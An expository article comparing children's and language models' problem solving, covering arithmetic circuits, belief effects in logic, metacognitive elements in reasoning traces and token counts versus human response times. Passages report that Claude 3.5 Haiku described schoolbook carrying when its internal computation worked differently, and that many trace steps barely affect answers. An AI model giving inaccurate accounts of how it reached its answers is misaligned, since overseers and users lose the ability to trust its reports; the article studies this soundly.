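Small grammatical words are another weak point, as "than" is in the marble problem. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about sentences while doing a second task. The second task led some models, but not others, to read implausible sentences as plausible, mainly when the content words alone suggested an ordinary event. An example would be "the bartender was blended by the cocktail", which reads as a bartender blending a cocktail if "was" and "by" are ignored.

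### How children add

Once a child has settled on 8 + 5, they can reach 13 in several ways. A beginner may count out both numbers, or start at 8 and count on five more. An older child may add 2 to make 10 and then add the other 3, or remember the answer. Researchers can partly separate counting from remembering by timing people. *A Rule-Based Computational Model of Cognitive Arithmetic* (2017) describes early work by Groen and Parkman, who found that people answer sums of two equal numbers, such as 4 + 4, faster than other sums.

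The psychologist Robert Siegler explained how a child chooses between these methods. In his account, memory links each sum to several possible answers, some of them wrong. If one link is strong enough to meet the child's standard of confidence, the child gives that answer. Otherwise, the child uses a slower method, such as counting on fingers. Each successful count strengthens the link to the right answer, so the child gradually retrieves more and counts less. Children use both methods during this change. A child may remember 5 + 5, count for 8 + 5, and remember 8 + 5 the following week.

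Larger sums need a written procedure. To add 36 and 59 in columns, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, for a total of 95. The procedure needs only single-digit facts, but a child doing this mentally has to remember the carried digit while adding the tens, which takes up working memory. Written procedures also lead to their own systematic errors, especially in subtraction.

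### How a model adds 36 and 59

Models in public use often pass larger calculations to a calculator program (*Close enough?*, 2026). Small models without one still make mistakes in multiplication. When a model does the calculation itself, researchers can examine its network to see how.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, when it adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, and traced how some features affect others. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to give a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and makes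 an answer ending in 5 more probable. Together, the two paths lead to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path resembles a child's memorised addition facts. But the model does not finish the units and then carry a 1 to the tens, because its estimate of the sum's size already supplies the tens. A process like this would explain why carrying made so little difference to the models that Opedal and colleagues tested, since there is no carried digit to store. This link is an inference, because the two studies used different models. It also does not establish whether carrying makes a reasoning model write more.

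The same feature for 6 and 9 was active in settings that do not look like sums. In one, the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature does part of the adding, and it is hard to explain if the model had only memorised whole sums. The way the model handles 36 and 59 does not fit well with the claim by Strohmaier and colleagues that a model given "three plus two is" does not calculate, but has learned that "five" usually follows. Their claim may still be right for single digits.

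When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do mental arithmetic directly. People can also be wrong about their own methods. In an anagram experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people followed a pattern without reporting it. The model's mistake suggests that a model's explanation may not be reliable evidence of how it worked. This mistake matters less when a student just needs to learn column addition, because the method the model described is correct.

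Anthropic reports that its tracing technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. The tracing also applies only to an answer given immediately. A model that writes out the columns first may get its answer partly by the schoolbook method. Carrying does not reliably predict difficulty in that case either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that some sums built to carry across many columns were easier for models than more varied sums with shorter runs of carries.

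Two studies of other models give different accounts of mental addition, neither of which resembles column addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models represent each number as a point on a spiral and combine two points to get the point for their sum. The spiral is a little like a ten-hour clock, on which moving 6 hours and then 9 leaves the hand at 5, except that it also records the number's size. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", many separate units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range.

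Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, studied the step before the calculation. In Llama 2, fewer than 5% of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, mattered much for simple sums. These heads focused on the numbers and the operation word, and later parts of the network then produced the answer. Disabling the important heads cut accuracy by about 70%. The model's two stages, finding the sum and working it out, are loosely similar to the stages in a child's solution. But the test sentences named the operation, as in "42 plus 34", so the results do not show what the same heads do with "5 fewer than Ben".

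Children generally find a sum harder inside a story than on its own, and the same may be true of models. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) retested models on the sums they had got wrong in word problems, this time in isolation, and they did much better. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because a solver that makes occasional random slips will usually get a missed sum right on a second try.

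### Beliefs and logic

With the planks, a solver goes wrong by ignoring what the words are about. In formal logic people more often make the opposite mistake, and judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Consider two arguments:

- All dogs are animals, and some animals are brown, so some dogs are brown.
- All dogs are animals, and some animals are cats, so some dogs are cats.

Both arguments are invalid because the animals in the second statement need not include any dogs. People notice this much more readily in the second argument. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

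Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave three kinds of newly written problems to people and to models including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The easiest asked, for example, what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models both did well on these, and their accuracy did not detectably depend on whether the answer was believable. When they judged arguments like the two about dogs, both were more accurate if belief and logic agreed, and both tended to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed.

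The third kind was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, a person has to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3. They do better when the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16 and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

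In this study, most people performed near chance even on realistic rules. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance, and only on those rules. The models were generally more accurate than people. They also did better on realistic rules than on other rules, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

Some evidence beyond average scores also suggests a similar process. On the two easier tasks, people and models tended to miss the same problems, even after the researchers controlled for problem type, and models were more confident where people answered faster. But on the card task their errors differed. People tended to pick the two cards named in the rule, while models did this less and more often picked a card that cannot test the rule, such as the F. This difference is uncertain because it partly depended on how the researchers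 scored the models' answers.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the effect of belief. Models may copy the faulty inferences in human writing, or people and models may each learn that believable conclusions are usually true, which makes belief a useful guide outside a logic test. The second explanation would also account for a child who subtracts on reading "fewer", since subtracting usually gives the right answer in school problems with that word.

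Other studies of models from the same period differ on how closely the models' errors resembled human ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023), GPT-3.5 got 57% of logic problems right when the content agreed with common belief, 61% when it consisted of symbols, and 31% when it contradicted belief. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) found that PaLM 2 models reasoned correctly on some arguments on which people do very badly. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which used well-known puzzles such as the Monty Hall problem, most wrong answers did not match the typical human mistake. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of its responses.

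*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests, perhaps because they recognise famous puzzles. These tests therefore leave few model errors to compare with people's. Both models and people still make mistakes on less familiar problems. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* used everyday questions about cause and effect, and found that changing a single word in a way that changed the right answer could produce similar failures in people and models. Different models also failed on largely the same questions, but this adds little evidence that models and people share a process, because the models learn from much of the same text.

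## Strategy and self-monitoring in longer problems

The problem about Anna's marbles takes one operation once the solver has understood it. In a longer problem, the solver also has to choose what to try first, notice when an approach is failing and decide whether to abandon it. Psychologists call this metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), divides it into monitoring, such as judging how an attempt is going, and control, such as planning or changing strategy. Students vary widely in both. Weak students often overestimate their ability and prepare too little, while underconfident students may put their effort in the wrong place.

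The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld studied metacognition using hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud while working on unfamiliar mathematics problems. He divided each attempt into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, exploring, implementing and verifying, and later added monitoring. His theory separates what solvers know from how they use it and, according to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), attributes experts' success more to planning, monitoring and evaluation than to knowledge.

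### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Li and colleagues compared how people and models reason through the same problems. From earlier work in cognitive science, they compiled 28 elements of reasoning in four groups. In one of their problems, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person, and the solver has to work out what is happening and what to do. It can illustrate all four groups:

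- Reasoning invariants (4 elements) are properties that sound reasoning keeps throughout. A solver with logical coherence does not conclude both that the friend cares and that the friend is indifferent.
- Metacognitive controls (5) select and monitor the solver's own thinking. One participant showed self-awareness by recognising that the delays hurt because quick replies matter to them.
- Representations (7) are ways of organising information. A solver who traces the hurt to a mismatch in texting habits is using causal organisation.
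- Operations (12) are things a solver does with that information. Picking out the contrast between the friend's texting and their behaviour in person is selective attention.

To compare people and models directly, the researchers wrote 30 problems. Ten were story problems with definite answers, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten asked for an analysis of a case with no single right answer. On Prolific, 236 adults thought aloud and produced 1,346 usable transcripts. Fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, each produced one trace per problem, 450 in all. GPT-4.1 then marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if present.

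The models' traces had a median length of 475 words against 326, and longer traces contain more elements. To correct for this, Li and colleagues multiplied each score by log 368 / log w, where w is the trace's word count and 368 is the median for all traces. A score of 2 becomes 1.92 in a trace of 475 words and 2.04 in one of 326. They used logarithms because scores level off as traces grow. The correction is mild, so length may still explain part of any remaining difference.

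Scoring by a model makes a study of this size practical but adds error. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured that error on the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, a player can work out 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. The researchers had 640 people think aloud as they played, and used language models to turn the transcripts into maps of the moves each player considered. All seven models agreed less with two human coders than the coders agreed with each other, though the best came fairly close. The human coders needed about eight hours each for 50 attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 in under two hours for $74. A move such as 8 ÷ 8 is easier to recognise than "conceptual processing", so GPT-4.1 probably made more errors when scoring the 28 elements.

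### What people and models share

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. After the correction for length, 25 of the 28 elements scored higher in models, with sequential organisation (putting steps in order) 67% higher. Two metacognitive controls scored higher in people. Context awareness (attention to one's circumstances and to others involved) was 22% higher, and self-awareness was 7.5% higher. Spatial organisation was almost absent from both groups.

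The higher scores are not proof that models reason more thoroughly, because people thinking aloud leave familiar steps unsaid. On the problem about the friend, one model wrote that it would start by breaking down the situation, and GPT-4.1 labelled this as decomposition. A person might take the same step silently.

When people think aloud, the effect of speaking on their performance probably matters less than the thoughts they leave out. In the Game of 24, thinking aloud slowed players from about 118 to 125 seconds a puzzle. They solved 49% of the puzzles, compared with 53% for players who were not asked to speak, but the difference in success rate could be due to chance. However, Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings that contained nothing relevant to the puzzle.

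The problems themselves may also explain why people showed more self-awareness. The problem about the friend is written as if the solver were the person who feels hurt. The participant talked about their own feelings, while the model discussed a situation that "the user described". This difference is weak evidence of how well either would monitor a calculation.

### How failed attempts look

Failures are easier to recognise from people's working than from models'. The table gives average scores, corrected for length, for four of the elements.

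| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Verification (checking steps) | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation (judging progress) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

When people get a problem wrong, their reasoning usually becomes much less coherent, but models' reasoning stays almost as coherent, possibly because they produce locally consistent text by default. A teacher who relies on muddled working to spot confusion may therefore miss a model's mistake. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models remain too coherent even when they imitate novices thinking aloud. Missing checks are a better warning sign in a model, since verification and evaluation both fall by more than half when it gets a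 problem wrong.

Participants who failed also voiced doubt, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." Metacognitive controls made up 25% of the total score in incorrect human traces and 17% in correct ones. But in the table, self-awareness was barely higher in the incorrect traces. Its share was larger mainly because people who failed did less of almost everything else, including working forward from known facts and breaking the problem into parts.

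There are other possible explanations for the contrast in coherence. GPT-4.1 both scored the coherence of the traces and graded the answers, so any bias toward orderly answers would make the two scores correlate. When a problem has no checkable answer, the grading procedure uses an answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reference, which may put rambling speech at a disadvantage. Some paid volunteers may also have made little effort. Li and colleagues excluded only transcripts that were three words or shorter or not in English, and a quarter of those they kept had fewer than about 170 words. Students working for a grade might be more coherent even when they get the answer wrong.

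People were right 38% of the time, while the published averages imply that the models were right about 80% of the time. The evidence on how models fail therefore comes from only about 90 traces.

In the Game of 24, by contrast, people who did not find the answer tried more operations than those who did. A player can see that a result is not 24 and keep trying until time runs out, whereas someone analysing a case has no such signal and may stop after a poor answer.

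### Checking when there is no clear answer

Both people and models showed fewer elements on case analyses than on story problems, but checking declined much more in models. Their verification score fell by 0.76 and their evaluation score by 0.72, compared with 0.16 and 0.08 for people. Goal management, which means setting and adjusting goals, fell by 0.38 in models and rose by 0.08 in people. Self-awareness fell by 0.16 in models and rose by 0.12 in people.

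Li and colleagues conclude that people monitor themselves more when they are uncertain, whereas models do so more when they can check an answer. This would make sense for models that learned to reason on problems whose answers a program can mark. But the increases in people are small, and the models checked more to begin with, so their checking had more room to fall. Other kinds of control increased in both groups. Strategy selection, or choosing an approach, rose by 0.67 in models and 0.52 in people, and context awareness also rose more in models. On case analyses, the models still discussed how to approach the problem but did less to check whether their approach was working.

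Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), a separate team, found in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* that one model checked most on easy problems. They used GPT-5 to label each sentence of models' working as one of Schoenfeld's episodes or as giving the answer, a category they added. GPT-5 agreed with human labels 86% of the time. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B used 56% of its tokens for verifying on primary-school word problems, but only 11% on olympiad-level mathematics. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 8% and 10%, so the pattern may be specific to particular models.

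### Which step comes first

A solver can use all the right elements in an unhelpful order. To study this, Li and colleagues turned each trace into a graph of its elements, with links showing whether one passage follows another, lies inside it or covers nearly the same text. They summarised each group of traces using paths of up to seven elements. The typical path starts with the most common first element and repeatedly follows the most common link to a new one. The successful path follows the elements and links most strongly associated with correct answers.

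They measured this association with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[p(e, c) / (p(e) × p(c))] / −ln p(e, c)

Here p(e) is the share of traces that contain the element or link, p(c) is the share that are correct, and p(e, c) is the share that meet both conditions. NPMI is 0 when the element or link is unrelated to correctness and 1 when the two always occur together. Suppose 40 of 100 traces contain selective attention, 50 are correct, and 30 meet both conditions. By chance, 20 would meet both, so the NPMI is ln(1.5) / −ln(0.3) ≈ 0.34.

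In a much larger set of model traces, models typically began both algorithmic and diagnosis problems with forward chaining, or reasoning from known facts towards the goal. The successful path began with selective attention, but models tended to start building a solution before deciding which features of the problem mattered. Novices make a similar mistake when they see a spring and immediately apply F = −kx.

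This was only a tendency. Forward chaining came first more often than any other element, but in only 36% of algorithmic traces and 45% of diagnosis traces. On the story problems that people and models both solved, the successful paths of both groups began with forward chaining, but the models' typical path on case analyses did not include it. The paths are also composites, so a single trace may not follow one from start to finish.

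Li, Fan and colleagues found a different pattern on the olympiad problems. In the 410,991 sentences they labelled from 15 models, the reasoning models usually began by reading, analysing and planning. They calculated most in the middle and checked more towards the end. The two results are compatible if a model starts drawing conclusions while it is still analysing the problem, because the same sentence could count as analysis in one study and as forward chaining in the other. It is still unclear from these results how often models skip the first stage.

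Success was also related to what a model did after exploring. Exploring means trying out an idea without committing to it, for example by testing small cases. In 500 traces, correct solutions more often moved from exploring to monitoring, such as remarking that the work was getting messy, or back to analysing the problem. Incorrect solutions more often went straight from exploring to verifying or answering. Exploration also tended to make up a larger share of incorrect solutions. The problem's difficulty may explain some of this, because hard problems lead to both more exploration and more wrong answers.

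### Telling models what to do first

Li and colleagues then tested whether a better order of steps would improve answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the successful path for each of 11 problem types into written instructions. For dilemmas, the first step was to identify the values, people and constraints in conflict, and only later to organise and compare possible responses. Fifteen models answered 50 problems of each type with and without the instructions. Each model had originally answered half of its problems correctly. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

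| Models, grouped by accuracy without guidance | All types | Well-structured | Loosely defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

The strongest models gained 18.8 points on dilemmas, 8.4 on case analyses and 2.0 on design problems. The weakest group's score on loosely defined problems barely changed, so its losses came from other types of problem. Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is demanding, so weaker models lose more from the disruption than they gain from the plan. The researchers take the strong models' gains as evidence that these models can already carry out the useful steps but often do not do so unprompted.

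The instructions helped the strong models, but the results do not show that the order of steps was the reason. The researchers compared guidance only with no guidance, not with equally detailed advice in a different order. The instructions for dilemmas were the longest, at 1,215 words, and covered what to consider as well as when. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the reference answers for problems without a checkable answer, so its guidance may have made the models' answers more like its own. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. A fairer test would include human graders who did not know which answers came from guided models.

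*Think²* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a simpler cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluating. Prompting models to follow this cycle tripled the number of successful self-corrections. The cycle worked well with reasoning models but could burden models without a reasoning mode.

Stronger models may not gain more from guidance. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the 15 models without guidance, gained only 4 points on loosely defined problems, while the smaller Qwen3-14B gained 17. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best current ones, which may already choose a good order without help.

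### Whether written checks reflect real monitoring

A model can write "let me check" without finding anything out. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined more than a million reasoning traces for changes of strategy, such as switching from prime factorisation to Euclid's algorithm to find a common divisor. These changes were rare and seldom improved accuracy. Prompting a change when the model was very uncertain did improve it, which suggests that models often fail to change approach when doing so would help.

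Other research in 2026 has not settled how well models monitor themselves. Liu and colleagues cite some studies that found reflective behaviour resembling metacognition, and others that found models still far from judging their own confidence usefully. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since researchers often use "metacognition" for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its answer.

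In one test from *AwarenessBench* (2026), a model tries to solve a problem that contains both useful and useless conditions, then has to identify which ones were relevant. A model that solves the problem but misidentifies the conditions has failed to keep track of its own reasoning. The same test would work with students, who can also reach the right answer without being able to explain what it depended on.

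Students using a chatbot may see little of a model's checking, because the final solution leaves most of it out. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found that evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in models' internal traces but only 5.4% of those in their final solutions. Such a solution gives students a clean method but few examples of how to notice a mistake and recover from it.

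## Time and effort spent on a problem

Researchers can count the tokens in a model's reasoning trace and time a student without interpreting what the model writes or the student says. Psychologists often take a longer response time as a sign of more effort. In *Study of EEG characteristics while solving scientific problems with different mental effort* (2021), students took about 9 seconds on easy science problems and 35 seconds on hard ones, while their accuracy fell from 96% to 74%. Researchers have therefore asked whether reasoning models write the most on the problems that take people longest.

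### Comparing seconds with tokens

Timing the model would mostly measure the computer it runs on, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*, so researchers count tokens instead. For each problem, they take the number of tokens in the model's trace, C, and people's average response time, RT, and calculate the correlation between the logarithms:

r = corr(log C, log RT)

A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Taking logarithms makes the step from 5 to 10 seconds count as much as the step from 50 to 100, so a few very long attempts do not dominate the result. The measure compares only relative lengths, so it does not assume that a token is equivalent to some fraction of a second of a person's time.

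*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the time people took to solve problems with the number of tokens the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated. The version published in the journal *PNAS* covered seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning about short stories, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver studies pairs of coloured grids to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

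De Varda (2025) found that the correlation between time and token count averaged 0.57 within a single task. It was 0.97 across tasks, using each task's average time and average token count, and 0.92 across individual problems from all the tasks together. An invented example shows how the last two figures can be so much higher than the first.

| Task | People's times on three problems (seconds) | Average | Model's tokens on the same problems | Average |
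|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 2, 4, 8 | 4.7 | 100, 50, 200 | 117 |
| Logic | 10, 20, 40 | 23.3 | 300, 150, 600 | 350 |
| Grids | 50, 100, 200 | 116.7 | 1,800, 900, 3,600 | 2,100 |

In every row, people take twice as long on the second problem as on the first, but the model writes half as much. The correlation between people's time and the length of the model's output is therefore only 0.50 within each task. The averages of both measures rise together from row to row, with a correlation of 0.99. Pooling all nine problems gives 0.91, because the tasks differ from each other far more than the problems within a task do.

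The cross-task figure in the real study also comes from only seven points, and it shows that a model, like a person, does more work on a grid puzzle than on a sum. A teacher who wants to know which of two similar exercises will take students longer needs the within-task figure. Squaring that figure, 0.57, gives about 0.32, so token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in people's times within a typical task, on the logarithmic scale.

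The match extends to some other kinds of task. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation*, found it in three models making decisions about online content. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 invented words, found no general relationship between models' token counts and people's response times.

Models usually write more as problems get harder. Essentially every model did so in *GIM* (2026), a test whose problems each draw on several mental skills. But in a study described in The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. Most of the ten models in that study wrote more on harder versions of a task. But when the researchers joined two questions into one, no model's token count came close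 to the sum of its counts for the two questions asked separately.

### Three objections and the replies

In 2026 *PNAS* published three letters criticising the study, each with a reply. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued in the first, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, that a correlation does not show that the model needs the extra tokens. They varied how much OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning trace entirely. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six. On a set of 12 sums, the model wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that training examples pair harder problems with longer solutions, and that models simply reproduce this pattern.

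De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace is linked to accuracy and reflects the main things that make a problem complex. Accuracy is also an imprecise measure of effort. A student who checks an easy sum three times has done more work without becoming more accurate, and the reasoning models already got nearly all the arithmetic right. Still, if a model does equally well without a trace, it did not need the trace to reach the answer. The number of tokens then measures how much the model writes, and only indirectly how much work the problem requires.

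Hu and Wang (2026) summarise the other two exchanges in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. Hu argued in a letter that a trace may be scaffolding, meaning text that helps the model produce its later tokens without describing the computation behind them. A study cited in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026) gives some support for this. It found that 30% to 60% of the steps in models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

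The reply to Hu was that a trace's length can predict how long people take even if the trace isn't faithful. People's spoken reports are similarly useful, though they leave much out. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. This defence justifies using a trace's length as a predictor, but gives no reason to trust its content as a description of the model's method.

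In the remaining letter, Dujmović compared a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. Both might take longer over the same journeys, for instance, although only the bird flaps its wings. De Varda and colleagues accepted that they had not shown a shared mechanism, but said the match needs explaining. One possible explanation is that a problem with more parts takes more work by almost any method. The methods can differ even in simple arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, while a child works column by column.

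### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on a model's reasoning effort. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. If more computation brings a model closer to human reasoning, the correlation with people's times should rise with the setting. If too much reasoning is as unlike human reasoning as too little, the correlation should peak at medium.

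The within-task correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 across six of the original tasks (all but the grid puzzles), but they hardly changed with the setting. The cross-task correlation was 0.89 at all three levels.

However, the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low. The change was larger on tasks with longer traces, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang acknowledge that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if trace length does not change. Vankov and colleagues used the same settings on the larger model, so this problem also affects that part of their experiment, but not their condition with no trace. Hu and Wang's statistical tests also gave only weak evidence that the setting had no effect on the match. Their Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43 mean that the data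 were a little over twice as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training has already determined how much a model writes on each kind of problem. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* offers some support, with evidence that a model's internal activity sets the approximate length of the trace before the model writes anything. If so, part of a trace's length reflects a first estimate of the problem's difficulty rather than how the work went.

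Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum: addition against subtraction, sums without a carry against sums with one, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The 48 are closer to 16 independent comparisons, because each was repeated at every effort setting and the settings made so little difference. The tally also shows only which version took more writing, not how much more, so it is compatible with Vankov and colleagues' finding that one-digit and two-digit sums took a similar number of tokens.

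Carrying made almost no difference to the accuracy of the older models that Opedal and colleagues tested, but it can affect the length of a trace. People took reliably longer over sums with a carry when the numbers appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words. The larger model's traces showed the same pattern at all three settings, while the smaller model's did not. A general tendency to produce long traces would not explain why the effect depends on whether the numbers appear as digits or words. The evidence is modest, though, because the carry effect for digits fell just short of significance with the two models combined, and an effect that is significant for digits but not for words does not prove that the two formats differ.

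### Copied traces and everyday explanations

Training matters more than the effort setting. Developers often make a cheaper reasoning model by training it to copy the traces of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment by Hu and other colleagues in which models trained by rewarding correct answers had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's times. Models distilled from them averaged only 0.34, although their working still looked like extended reasoning.

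This result is some evidence against the idea that models match people because they imitate long solutions to hard problems, since imitation should then have preserved the match. It does not refute the idea, because the copying models are usually smaller than the models they copy, and a weaker model may find different problems hard.

A model might also learn which forms of problem are hard and write more whenever it sees one. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this by using problems whose form doesn't reveal how hard they are. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the later observation is "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The solver has to decide whether this happened because Alec jumped up in front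 of everyone or because Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the form of the sentences doesn't show this.

The study used 160 such problems. Each of 120 people answered 40, and each of seven reasoning models answered all 160. Longer problems took people longer to read, and problem length correlated with response time at 0.67. Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which remove the part of both response times and token counts that problem length predicts.

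The correlation remained for every reasoning model, ranging from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. But DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning mode and wrote out its steps when asked, also had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.33 was not reliably higher than DeepSeek-V3's. Reasoning training may therefore strengthen the correlation without being its only source.

A single trace is also a noisy measure. The original comparison with people averaged over many participants but used only one trace from each model, which put the models at a disadvantage. Arthur ran gpt-oss-20b 25 times on each problem, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and averaged the token counts. Its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.23 to 0.32.

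### Persisting and giving up

Two solvers can find the same problems hard but respond differently. One student may stop as soon as an exercise looks hopeless, while another writes three pages and still gets it wrong. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) separates noticing that a problem is difficult from deciding whether to continue. The study reanalyses data from de Varda and colleagues on three tasks and six reasoning models.

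The two are easy to confuse, because a hard problem takes longer and also produces more failures. To separate them, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, using this model:

log t = α + βc + γ(c × m) + solver + problem + error

Here t is the time or token count, c is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and m is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person. The problem term accounts for some problems taking everyone longer. β shows how much longer people's successful attempts are than their failed ones, and γ shows how much models differ from people in this respect.

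The two middle columns of the table give the results of separate analyses of people and models. A positive number there means that successful attempts were longer. The last column gives γ from the joint analysis, which estimates the difficulty of each problem from people and models together, so γ is not simply the difference between the other two columns.

| Task | People | Models | Difference, joint analysis |
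|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured grids | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The intuitive problems showed the same pattern, but the difference for people could be due to chance. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models in the separate analyses. The joint analysis still found a difference between people and models, but each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so this is the weakest of the three results.

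The data have other limits. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the analysis can compare different models on the same puzzle but not one model's good and bad attempts at it. The records also do not identify individual people, so it is unclear whether persisting helps people succeed or whether the people who succeed are generally slower and more careful. The grids were also very hard for the models (QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 wrong), and stronger models might behave differently.

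Wang explains the pattern by asking what a solver expects to gain from continuing. Another step is worth taking if

E[V(next) − V(now)] − κ > 0

where V is the value of stopping with the best answer available at that moment, E is the expected value, and κ is the cost of the step. Suppose a student working on a 10-mark question thinks that another minute would raise the chance of solving it from 20% to 25%. The expected gain is half a mark. If the student would rather have the minute, it makes sense to stop.

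A model may continue past this point because its training makes further steps seem promising, or because training rewarded some feature of longer responses unrelated to accuracy. It could also be following a policy that finds more answers overall but produces some long failures. Wang proposes giving the same model different, randomly chosen token limits on the same problems. If the traces keep growing after accuracy stops rising, the extra writing isn't helping the model solve them.

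### Pauses and long working in teaching

A student who pauses for a long time may be working through the problem rather than lost. In *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* (2026), an eye-tracking study, people who reasoned better spent longer on the problem before they first looked at the answer options. A tutor who steps in after a few seconds of silence may interrupt that work.

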